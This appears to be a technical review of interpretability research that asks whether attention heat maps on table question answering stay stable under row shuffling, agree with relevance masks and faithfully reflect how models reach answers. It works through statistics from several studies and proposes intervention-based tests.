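Dong and colleagues examined attention in one example, a table of nine Australian sports competitions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to identify the competition with the largest average match attendance, which was the State of Origin series, with 62,202. It answered correctly with the original table but incorrectly with the order the search had found.

After the reordering, attention to the cell with the competition's name fell from 0.0149 to 0.0032, a factor of 4.6. Attention to the cell with its attendance fell from 0.0082 to 0.0025, a factor of 3.3. Cells from unrelated competitions now received the most attention. Dong and colleagues conclude that the new layout misdirected the model's search for evidence.

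This is hard to judge from the two answers. The original answer is a short paragraph that names only the winner. The other copies seven of the nine rows, including the correct one, and breaks off after giving the maximum as "62". The model had apparently found the right number but never named the competition.

The attention scores are averages over the tokens of these two different answers. We would expect a model to attend to Super Rugby while it copies a row about Super Rugby. A model that copies seven rows will spread its attention over all of them, even if it has no trouble finding the largest value. So the lower scores may result from what the model was writing, rather than being the reason it went wrong. Supplying the same answer text with both tables, and measuring attention from the same tokens, would remove this problem.

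A second measurement in the same example avoids this problem because it uses attention between table tokens, which come before the answer. Attention from the first token of each row to the last token of the row above rose from 0.017 to 0.026. Those two tokens are neighbours only because software wrote the table as a string. Attention within rows fell slightly, from 0.0093 to 0.0086.

In this example, a large drop in attention to the evidence accompanied a wrong answer. We can't tell from one example how often that happens, and we don't have a comparison with orders in which the model still answered correctly. Attention to the two cells might have fallen just as far in those. Running the same table in twenty random orders would be a simple first check.

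### Position bias in newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* gives a more recent picture of answers, with models from Qwen3-1.7B up to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. One of its tasks uses about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The researchers put the correct option at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and calculated the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. Here are the gaps in English, in percentage points, without the long reasoning of "thinking" mode:

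| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct, with five examples | Step by step, with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning makes accuracy nearly uniform for several models, including DeepSeek-V4. The study describes this benefit as consistent, but GPT-5.2 is an exception. Its accuracy gap stays at 3.6 points without examples and grows from 2.2 to 8.1 points with them.

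The gaps are often larger in other languages, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B has a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap is at most 3.4 points in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. A model with nearly uniform results in English may therefore still have a large gap in another language.

In the other task, which is closer to reading a table, the model gets 20 documents, only one of which contains the answer, and the researchers place that document at five different positions. Gaps in English range from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 to 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most models do better when the document is at the beginning or end, whereas in the multiple-choice task they tend to favour the first option.

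Thinking mode made accuracy more uniform on this task too, although the study tested it only on the two DeepSeek models. In 28% of the cases the researchers examined where DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking, the model without thinking had cited supporting documents but missed the most relevant one. An attention map might reveal errors of that kind, but the study didn't measure attention.

### Average accuracy can hide changed answers

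Individual answers can change even when the accuracy gap between positions is small. Suppose moving the relevant document changes the outcome on 10% of questions, with as many becoming correct as incorrect. Expected accuracy would be the same at every position, but with 500 questions and five positions, as in the document task, we calculate that random variation would still produce a gap of about 2.3 points. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English is therefore compatible with one answer in ten changing each time the document moves.

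Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, tested six models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on WikiTableQuestions (WTQ). Swapping columns left average accuracy at 25%, but 15% of the answers switched between right and wrong, about half in each direction.

*Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports a smaller test with four candidate answers to each of 97 maths problems. The average differences after reordering were also small, although individual outcomes changed.

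*PRISM* (2026) had a judge model score 16 summaries of the same document in a single prompt, and repeated this with 32 different orders. Fixed position effects, such as a lower score for whichever summary came first, explained only 2.7% of the variation caused by reordering. Another 93% depended on the combination of order and summary, so a given order helped some summaries and hurt others. For this judge, subtracting a position curve, as in the previous section, would remove almost none of the instability.

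To find out whether attention and answers change together, we need the outcome of each question in each order, not just the accuracy at each position.

### A correlation across five types of reordering

Bhandari and colleagues come closest to the comparison we want, because they measured attention and accuracy on the same tables. They changed WTQ tables in five ways: swapping rows, swapping columns, transposing the table (turning rows into columns), and transposing it with either kind of swap. For each type, they calculated the average change in accuracy and in attention entropy, which measures how spread out attention is:

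$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. If a token has equal attention weights on four others, the entropy is 1.39. If one weight is 0.97 and the other three are 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the types of change that altered attention entropy most also tended to lower accuracy most, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.037). Bhandari and colleagues conclude that attention entropy is a crucial indicator of the harm done by reordering.

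That correlation was calculated from five data points, one for each type of change. Five items have 120 possible rankings, and 10 of them give a correlation of at least 0.90 in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.083. The published p-value matches an approximation that is unreliable for so few points.

The study also calculated a correlation for each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and found the highest values in the middle layers. With five points per correlation, we would expect about 43 heads to reach 0.90 by chance, so a high value for any single head means little.

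The correlation was positive for nearly all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But every combination used the same five changes, and three of them transpose the table. Transposing alters the whole layout, which could both disturb attention and lower accuracy in most models. That would produce a positive correlation even if attention were unrelated to answers after an ordinary row shuffle.

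Entropy also doesn't depend on which cells get the attention. If a shuffle moved a weight of 0.97 from Bob's salary to Carla's, the heat map would highlight the wrong employee, but the entropy would still be 0.17.

The biggest limitation is that the results are averaged across tables. A row swap might change attention on half of the tables and answers on the other half. The averages would then show both effects, even though no single table had both.

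### Evidence from lists of documents

In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that models attend more to documents at the beginning and end of a list than to those in the middle. Moving the most important documents to the positions that receive the most attention improved answers in ten models. This makes a link between attention and answers plausible, but moving a document also changes which other documents its tokens can attend to, so the extra attention may not have caused the improvement.

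*LongCrafter* (2026) placed the relevant document at five positions among 20 and measured accuracy and attention to the evidence. Training on its data made answers more robust to position and gave the highest attention to the evidence at every position. These results are again averages over questions, and the training could have improved robustness and attention separately.

In *Mixing Matters* (2026), Behera, Solanki and Anand compared whole models and found that transformers with more attention concentrated on the first tokens of the prompt also gained more when the relevant document came first. However, the models differed in size, and larger models might have both traits for unrelated reasons.

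Only *Stable-RAG* (2026) compares individual questions. In its experiments, shuffling the retrieved documents changed the model's internal vectors more on questions whose answers were sensitive to order than on questions with stable answers. The difference was greatest in the later layers. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the model calculates its answer from the last layer's vectors, so a different answer requires different vectors. Attention weights have no such direct connection to the output, so the finding may not extend to them.

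### Explanations that change while the answer stays the same

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often an explanation changes when the prediction doesn't. They made small edits to news articles and reviews, such as adding typos, deleting words, substituting synonyms and shuffling nearby words. They identified the most important word in each text by deleting one word at a time. Among texts whose predicted label stayed the same, the most important word changed in 47.1% of cases for BERT and 7.5% for Llama-3.1-70B.

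These explanations don't use attention, and the edits aren't irrelevant reorderings. Some edits delete words, possibly including the most important one. Still, the figures show that an explanation can change a lot while the label stays the same.

These results also appear to contradict the row-shuffle test, in which the two models trained with bidirectional attention from the start were more stable. One possible reason is size, since Llama-3.1-70B has over 600 times as many parameters as BERT. Another could be that Zhang and colleagues chose the leftmost word when several were equally important. If a model is so confident that no single deletion affects its output, all the words tie and this rule picks the first one both before and after the edit, so the explanation looks stable.

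*How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) measured how shuffling documents affects the relevance scores derived from a model's attention. Without a correction for position, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the rankings from the original and shuffled inputs was at most 0.285, so at most about 64% of document pairs kept their relative ranking, compared with 50% by chance. With the correction, the correlation was about twice as high. The experiment did not include written answers, so we don't know how many would have stayed the same.

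### Wrong answers with attention on the right evidence

The reverse case is better documented, although mostly outside reordering experiments. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) gave models a sequence of letters and asked whether the current letter matched the one a fixed number of places earlier. When a model missed a match, the attention heads that normally locate the earlier letter attended elsewhere only 7 to 16% of the time.

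The researchers trained a classifier to read the answer from those heads' outputs to find where it went wrong. In 41 to 57% of the misses, the outputs indicated the wrong answer even though attention was on the right letter. In another 27 to 43%, the outputs indicated the right answer, but later layers lost it. An attention map would have looked correct in both cases.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found something similar in models that answer questions about images. Their deeper layers attended more to the relevant part of the image than to the rest, even when the answer was wrong. In another set of visual tests, *Mind's Eye* (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 between attention to the correct option and a correct answer, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in correctness.

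*TRACE* (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. It tested five audio models by varying each input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. The answers changed in 9.3 to 20.1% of cases, while the share of the explanation that fell on the relevant sound moved by only about 0.105 on average. *TRACE* concludes that answers and explanations are not tightly coupled.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The relevant sound's share was only around 0.32 to 0.37 in the figures given for two of the models, so a change of 0.105 is almost a third of it. The average also seems to include the variations that left the answer unchanged, so the explanations could have changed much more in the cases where the answer did change.

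### The missing test

The missing study would shuffle the rows of many tables, several times each, and record how the explanation and the probability of the correct answer change with each shuffle. The change in the explanation, $D$, could be 1 minus the cosine similarity between the cell scores before and after the shuffle.

Log-odds, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are better than raw probabilities for measuring how much the answer shifts. A fall from 0.98 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.54 to 0.46 are both 0.08, but the first multiplies the model's chance of being wrong by five. In log-odds, the falls are 1.69 and 0.32.

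The analysis also has to separate the effect of attention from question difficulty. A hard question may have both scattered attention and an uncertain answer, so both could change a lot after any shuffle. Here is an invented example with two questions and four shuffles of each:

| | Change in explanation | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04 |
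| Hard question | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, 0.40 |

Over all eight shuffles, the change in the explanation and the change in the answer have a correlation of 0.95, but within each question the correlation is zero. We can use a larger change in the explanation to identify a hard question, but not to predict which shuffle of it will change the answer.

A regression can make the comparison within each table. For table $i$ and shuffle $g$:

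$$|\Delta \ell_{ig}| = \alpha_i + \beta D_{ig} + \gamma P_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

The term $\alpha_i$ gives every table its own baseline, which absorbs the difficulty of the question, the size of the table and anything else that shuffling doesn't change. $P_{ig}$ is how far the relevant row moved, and $\varepsilon_{ig}$ is noise. We include $P_{ig}$ because moving that row could affect attention and the answer separately. If $\beta$ is clearly positive, shuffles that change the explanation more also tend to change the answer more, even when the relevant row moves the same distance. If $\beta$ is close to zero, a change in the heat map doesn't indicate that the answer has changed.

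*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) applied a simpler version to a different problem. For questions containing a false claim, it compared the share of attention on the claim between right and wrong answers, controlling for the claim's length. The share was higher for wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. But each question appeared in only one form, so the difference could still reflect how hard the questions were.

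Behera and colleagues moved one relevant document through ten positions while keeping the question and the nine other documents the same. As controls, they ran each question without the relevant document, to see how often the model could answer anyway, and with only that document, to see whether it could answer at all. Both controls would also help with tables, where the equivalents are removing the relevant row and keeping only that row. Removing the relevant row would identify answers the model knows from training. Bhandari and colleagues found that their larger models answered 6% of WTQ questions correctly with no table, and on those questions attention to the table may have nothing to do with the answer.

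Kwok and colleagues' shuffle test already provides most of the necessary data. Its 319 tables, with up to four shuffles each, give at most 1,276 comparisons, which we estimate is enough to detect a within-table correlation of about 0.09. For Qwen3-VL-8B, we would still need to score the correct answer in each row order, which takes no new training and little computing time.

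## What does a stable explanation show about reasoning?

Suppose an explanation gives all nine data cells in the payroll the same score for every question and row order. Every cell keeps its score when the rows move, so the equivariance score is 1 and the AUROC spread is zero. Yet the explanation does not show how the model found Bob's salary, because it would be identical for a question about Carla's department.

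An explanation that gives every data cell the same score can be accurate. For example, if the question is how many cells contain an entry, every cell matters equally. But the explanation is just as stable when it is useless, so we can't use its stability to tell whether it is accurate.

### Stability, agreement, faithfulness and correctness

We need a fourth property, faithfulness, in addition to stability, agreement with the relevance mask and the correctness of the answer. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this from what a person would have done with the same input.

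Any of these properties can hold without the other three. Suppose the rows are in the order Alice, Bob, Carla, and we ask two models what Bob earns. The first always copies the salary in the last row, so it answers 83000. The second looks up Bob's row and answers 95000. We can pair them with four invented explanations:

| The only property that holds | Answer | Cells that the explanation highlights |
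|---|---|---|
| Stability | 83000 | All cells equally |
| Agreement with human judgement | 83000 | Name and salary in the middle row |
| Faithfulness | 83000 | Salary in the last row |
| Correctness | 95000 | Name and salary in the first row |

The second explanation agrees with the relevance mask only because Bob happens to be in the middle. The third is unstable because the model copies a different employee's salary when the last row changes.

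*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, describes a test in which consistent scores under controlled input changes count as a sign of greater faithfulness. The last-row copier is a counterexample, since its only faithful explanation would fail that test. Stability does not prove an explanation right, and instability proves one wrong only when the model is exactly invariant, the case covered in the earlier section on permutation invariance.

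The uniform explanation also passes some tests of faithfulness. One test in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and a blank one. If the probability of 95000 is 0.90 with the table and 0.09 with a blank table, the difference is 0.81. Giving each of the nine cells a score of 0.09 passes the test because the scores add up to exactly 0.81.

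Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a related problem in a pair of tests that use each token's score as a probability. The first test keeps each token with that probability and rewards small changes in the output. The second removes each token with that probability and rewards large changes. An explanation with higher scores overall therefore keeps more text in the first test and removes more in the second. If every score is 1, the first test leaves the input untouched and the second deletes all of it, so by their formulas this uniform explanation gets 1 on both tests, the maximum for the first. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps or removes the same expected share of the text, and the uniform explanation then does no better than random deletion.

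### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers and question-answering models with a single attention layer. They found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based importance. When they shuffled a trained model's attention weights, or replaced them with very different ones found by search, the predictions often barely changed. They argued that if two very different sets of weights give the same prediction, neither can be a faithful explanation of it.

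Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide a valid explanation without being the only one.

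They then tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions with fixed, equal weights. For sorting news articles by topic, the F1 score was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, it was 0.775 with learned attention and 0.706 with equal weights. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their later tests.

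In another test, they trained a simple model that processed each word without its neighbours, and told it how much weight to give each word. Some weights came from an ordinary attention model. Others came from an adversary, a model trained to make similar predictions with attention as different as possible. Here are the F1 scores on two medical datasets and two sets of film reviews:

| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
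|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary attention weights helped a different model on all four datasets, so they contained information about which words mattered. The adversary's weights were much worse on three datasets but equally good on Anemia, where two different heat maps seem to be about equally useful.

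A row shuffle avoids one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections, because the model itself computes the new attention weights with its trained parameters. But the shuffle also changes the input, so both heat maps could be faithful.

Also in 2019, Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes did great damage. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits this finding with encouraging researchers to disable parts of a model and measure the effect, rather than only look at attention patterns. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the use of attention when the aim is to score input tokens faithfully, since gradient and deletion methods exist for exactly that purpose.

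### What research on larger models has added

One answer is that attention is cheap, and that it can predict the effect of deletions if we combine the heads properly. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2, one of the methods in the password test described earlier. It gives each source $s$, such as a sentence or a token, the score

$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

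Here $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to the source, averaged over the answer's tokens. Each model has its own coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$. To learn them, the researchers blocked random halves of the input 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and fitted the coefficients to the resulting changes in the answer's probability.

They evaluated the scores in two ways. The first removes the five highest-scoring sources and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. The second removes random sets of sources and checks whether the summed scores predict the ranking of the effects. AT2 did about as well as methods that need many deletions for every new example. A plain average over all heads did much worse, especially for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. When asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, that model correctly answered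 21 yards, but its highest average attention was on a seemingly arbitrary token.

The cell scores of Kwok and colleagues are also plain averages over the heads of the last four layers. Nobody seems to have measured whether AT2's weighted scores are more stable than a plain average when rows are shuffled.

Changing attention directly has produced mixed results. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the match scores of function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in every head. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and seemed to get worse in one with 3 billion. In a fourth model, gains at some distances cancelled losses at others.

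Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing rather than controlling it. The experiment supports this for function words in small models. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five places back, while the distances at which they found no improvement were 40 to 90. They also didn't move attention away from the evidence for an answer, the change that would matter most for a table.

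Changing a few well-chosen attention weights can have a large effect. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes an experiment that increased two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention weights and three of 270,848 in Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After the edit, recall of a known fact prevailed over a competing mechanism in half of the cases in both models. Changing so few weights would barely alter an average over all heads.

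For tables, the best evidence comes from Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*. They set attention to all table tokens to zero in one quarter of a model's layers at a time. Doing this in the first or second quarter lowered performance by 44 to 65 points. In TAMA, a Llama model trained further on tables, performance dropped by 58.8 points for the first quarter, 56.3 for the second and only 6.5 for the last. The Qwen models' performance dropped sharply whichever quarter was blocked.

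The choice of layers in the stress test therefore matters. The last four layers may be informative for a Qwen model, but in a Llama model they could show attention that hardly affects the answer. Blocking attention to the whole table can show that a layer's attention to the table matters, but not that its most highlighted cell does.

Wang and colleagues also multiplied each attention weight by its value vector, because a large weight on a short vector may add little. A weight of 0.30 on a vector of length 0.1 adds 0.03, while a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 2 adds 0.10. By this measure, the system prompt contributed little in any layer, even though it received a lot of attention.

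They then took 200 lookup questions and checked whether the correct cell was among the 20 most attended cells in the middle layers. When it was, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. The correct cell was also among those 20 for 47.2% of Llama's wrong answers and 25.6% of Qwen's. This criterion is loose for small tables, since 20 cells chosen at random from 48 would include the correct one 42% of the time.

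Attention to the sources also does not reliably indicate errors in models that process sound and images. In *OmniTrace* (2026), a sentence's attention to its sources had a rank correlation of 0.60 with its actual dependence on them for audio and for images with text, but only 0.26 for video. Low attention to the audio helped identify one model's wrong answers (AUROC 0.74), but the same method did not work for the other types of input or for a second model.

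### Shuffling the relevance mask

The uniform explanation would fail a test that Kwok and colleagues ran on 20 questions from WTQ. They kept each model's attention fixed and calculated the share of its table attention that fell on the relevant cells:

$$R = \frac{\sum_c a^{(c)} m^{(c)}}{\sum_c a^{(c)}}$$

Here $a^{(c)}$ is the score of cell $c$, and $m^{(c)}$ is 1 if the relevance mask includes the cell and 0 if it doesn't. To check whether a model gets a high $R$ just by concentrating its attention on a few cells, whether or not they are relevant, they then replaced the true mask with random masks that marked the same number of cells. They used 50 random masks of each kind per question.

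| | Qwen3-VL-8B | ModernBERT | DiffuLLaMA | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mask | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Marks shuffled across the table | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| Marks shuffled within rows | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.111 |
| Marks shuffled within columns | 0.092 | 0.077 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| True mask ÷ shuffled across the table | 1.50 | 1.26 | 3.12 | 1.85 |

Over many shuffles across the whole table, the average $R$ is the share of cells that the mask marks, about 8% here, regardless of the attention pattern. The ratio in the last row therefore compares each model with uniform attention, which would give a ratio of 1. All four models did better than uniform attention, with p-values between 0.008 and 0.00001.

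Kwok and colleagues write that the diffusion models' advantage here tracks their advantage in stability, and that bidirectional training produces both. LLaDA fits this account, since it beats Qwen3-VL-8B on both measures. The other two models contradict it. ModernBERT has the smallest AUROC spread of the four but the lowest ratio. DiffuLLaMA is no more stable than Qwen3-VL-8B but has the highest ratio by far. With only four models and 20 questions, we can't conclude that agreement falls as stability rises, but these results don't support the claim that the two rise together.

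ModernBERT's result is weaker than its ratio suggests. Its true mask scores 0.100, and shuffling the marks within rows gives 0.099. Kwok and colleagues report that the true mask significantly beats every kind of random mask, but they list p-values only for shuffles across the whole table. They call that the hardest comparison, although shuffling within rows gives a higher score for all four models. They don't make clear whether the within-row shuffle keeps the marks in the right rows or in the right columns. Either way, ModernBERT seems to have attended more to the right row or the right column, but not specifically to the cell where they meet.

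The test measures agreement with human judgement more strictly than stability does. The test can't measure faithfulness, because it changes only the mask. The model never processes a different table, and the calculation doesn't use the model's answer.

### Attention overlap as a reward

Kwok and colleagues also used $R$ to guide a table-reasoning system, TABALIGN. One model writes a plan in which each step names the cells it needs, and Qwen3-VL-8B carries out the steps. After each step, the system scores how much of Qwen's attention to the table went to the named cells and returns the score as feedback. If the score stops improving, the system gives the answer from the step with the highest score.

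To compare rewards, they used Qwen3-VL-8B as the planner as well and changed only the feedback. The strongest text-based alternative was TABROUGE, which measures how much of the question's wording appears in the current version of the table. Here are the accuracies in percent:

| Reward | WTQ | MMQA | InfoTabs | TabFact | TAT-QA | HiTab | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABROUGE | 81.2 | 57.7 | 80.2 | 92.4 | 85.9 | 65.5 | 77.1 |
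| Attention overlap | 90.3 | 61.3 | 83.4 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 78.5 | 81.9 |

Most of the advantage comes from WTQ and HiTab. Kwok and colleagues also report an average of 70.0% with no reward, but on five of the six benchmarks the no-reward scores match those they give elsewhere for Qwen3-VL-8B alone. The difference from 70.0% therefore probably includes the benefit of planning.

A reward is useful if it is higher for good attempts than for bad ones. Suppose a model makes two independent attempts at a question, each with a 60% chance of being right. If, when exactly one is right, choosing the attempt with the higher reward selects it 80% of the time, accuracy rises from 60% to 74.4%. The calculation is the same whether attention to the right cells caused the correct answer or only tended to occur with it, for example because both are more common when a step is easy for the model. TABROUGE contains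 no information about the model's internal processing, yet it did better than the other text-based rewards.

A further experiment suggests that the reward doesn't depend much on which cells it checks. With human relevance masks in place of the planner's named cells, average accuracy was 88.3%. When Kwok and colleagues flipped each mark in those masks with a probability of 20%, accuracy was still 86.3%. We calculate that this would make about three quarters of the marked cells wrong in a table where 8% of the cells are relevant, as in the mask-shuffling test. Kwok and colleagues interpret the result as robustness to noise. Much of the benefit may instead come from having some feedback and a rule for when to stop. Each of the two averages covers only 60 attempts per benchmark, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

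### Information that takes another route

When Qwen3-VL-8B receives a table as an image, software turns the image into several hundred tokens that come before the question. Kwok and colleagues measured attention to these tokens from the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This attention was exactly zero in the last four layers for all 180 examples, and in all 36 layers for a subset of 30.

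An explanation based on that measurement would give the image no importance. Yet the same model averaged 74.3% accuracy on six benchmarks when tables were supplied as images. Kwok and colleagues suggest that information from the image reaches the last position through earlier text tokens. In the three-row example in the section on position, Carla's token similarly contains part of Bob's row and passes it on to the question.

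The exact zeros need an independent check. Softmax weights are never exactly zero unless a mask blocks the tokens or the numbers are too small for the computer to store. It would be surprising if rounding produced zeros for every image token in every head and layer. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that the image reached the model and that the attention weights added up to 1, but these checks don't rule out a mask that wrongly blocked the image tokens. Rerunning the questions with a blank image would show whether the model used the image in those runs. Even if the zeros are an error, information can still travel through intermediate tokens in any transformer with more than one layer.

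Information from the input can also reach the answer through text the model has already written. Suppose a model writes that Bob's row lists 95000, then gives 95000 as its final answer. It can copy the number from its own sentence, so the table may get almost no attention at that point. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by linking each generated step to the earlier steps and the input that influenced it. It tested whether deleting high-scoring sentences made the original output less likely. Adding these links to five existing methods improved the results in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets.

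### A test that changes the highlighted row

To test faithfulness, we can change the row that the explanation highlights and see whether the answer changes. We also need to make the same kind of change to a row that the explanation doesn't highlight, because any edit might disturb the model a little. In the payroll, we could change Bob's salary from 95000 to 91000 in one copy of the table and Carla's from 83000 to 79000 in another. If $\ell$ is the log-odds of the original answer, the extra effect of the highlighted row is

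$$E = \ell(\text{control row changed}) - \ell(\text{highlighted row changed})$$

Suppose the probability of 95000 is 0.94 after the change to Carla's row and 0.05 after the change to Bob's. The log-odds are 2.75 and −2.94, so $E$ is 5.7. The uniform explanation doesn't highlight any row, so we would have to choose one at random, and the average $E$ would be zero.

Changing a number is often better than deleting it, because the result is still an ordinary table of about the same length. For explanations to be faithful, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires scores to predict the effects of interventions that produce the kind of inputs used in training. The method of removal also affects the result. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), removing the words that one explanation ranked highest lowered the predicted probability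 by 0.664, while replacing them with a mask token lowered it by 0.598.

Deleting a row is still useful because it tests whether the model's answer depends on that row at all, as long as filler keeps the other rows in place. But deleting a row that supports the answer can have little effect if the model has already learned the fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) shows that a passage can support an answer and still get a low score for this reason. Invented payrolls avoid this problem, but a table of Olympic medals might not.

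Blocking attention to a row is another option, but it may not remove the row's influence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) zeroes the attention from the output to one reasoning step and describes this as an approximation, because later steps already contain some of that step's content. Huang and Chan propose running a deletion test twice, once with the original attention weights held fixed and once with the weights free to change. If deleting Bob's row has a large effect only when the weights are free to change, most of the effect comes from redirected attention.

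We can then repeat the test in more than one row order. Suppose the explanation highlights Bob's salary in the original order and Carla's after a shuffle, while the answer is 95000 both times. Changing each salary after the shuffle would tell us which of two explanations for the shift is right:

| After the shuffle | Change Bob's salary | Change Carla's salary |
|---|---|---|
| The model now relies on Carla's salary | Little effect | Answer changes |
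| The model still relies on Bob's salary | Answer changes | Little effect |

The new heat map is faithful in the first case and misleading in the second.

The test should also include questions to which row order matters. If we ask for the salary in the last row, the correct answer is 83000 when Carla is last and 95000 when Bob is. A good explanation should move from Carla's salary to Bob's. The questions that Dong and colleagues removed from their benchmarks because they depended on order would be a convenient source. We need both kinds of question, because a bad explanation can pass on either one alone:

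| Explanation | "What does Bob earn?" | "What is the salary in the last row?" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all cells | Stable, as it should be | Fails to move |
| Always the salary in the last row | Moves when it shouldn't | Moves, as it should |
| The cell that the question requires | Stable, as it should be | Moves, as it should |

The third explanation is what we would want for a model that answers both questions correctly. If the model gets one wrong, a faithful explanation should highlight the cell the model actually used, so we would still have to change that cell and see whether the answer changes.
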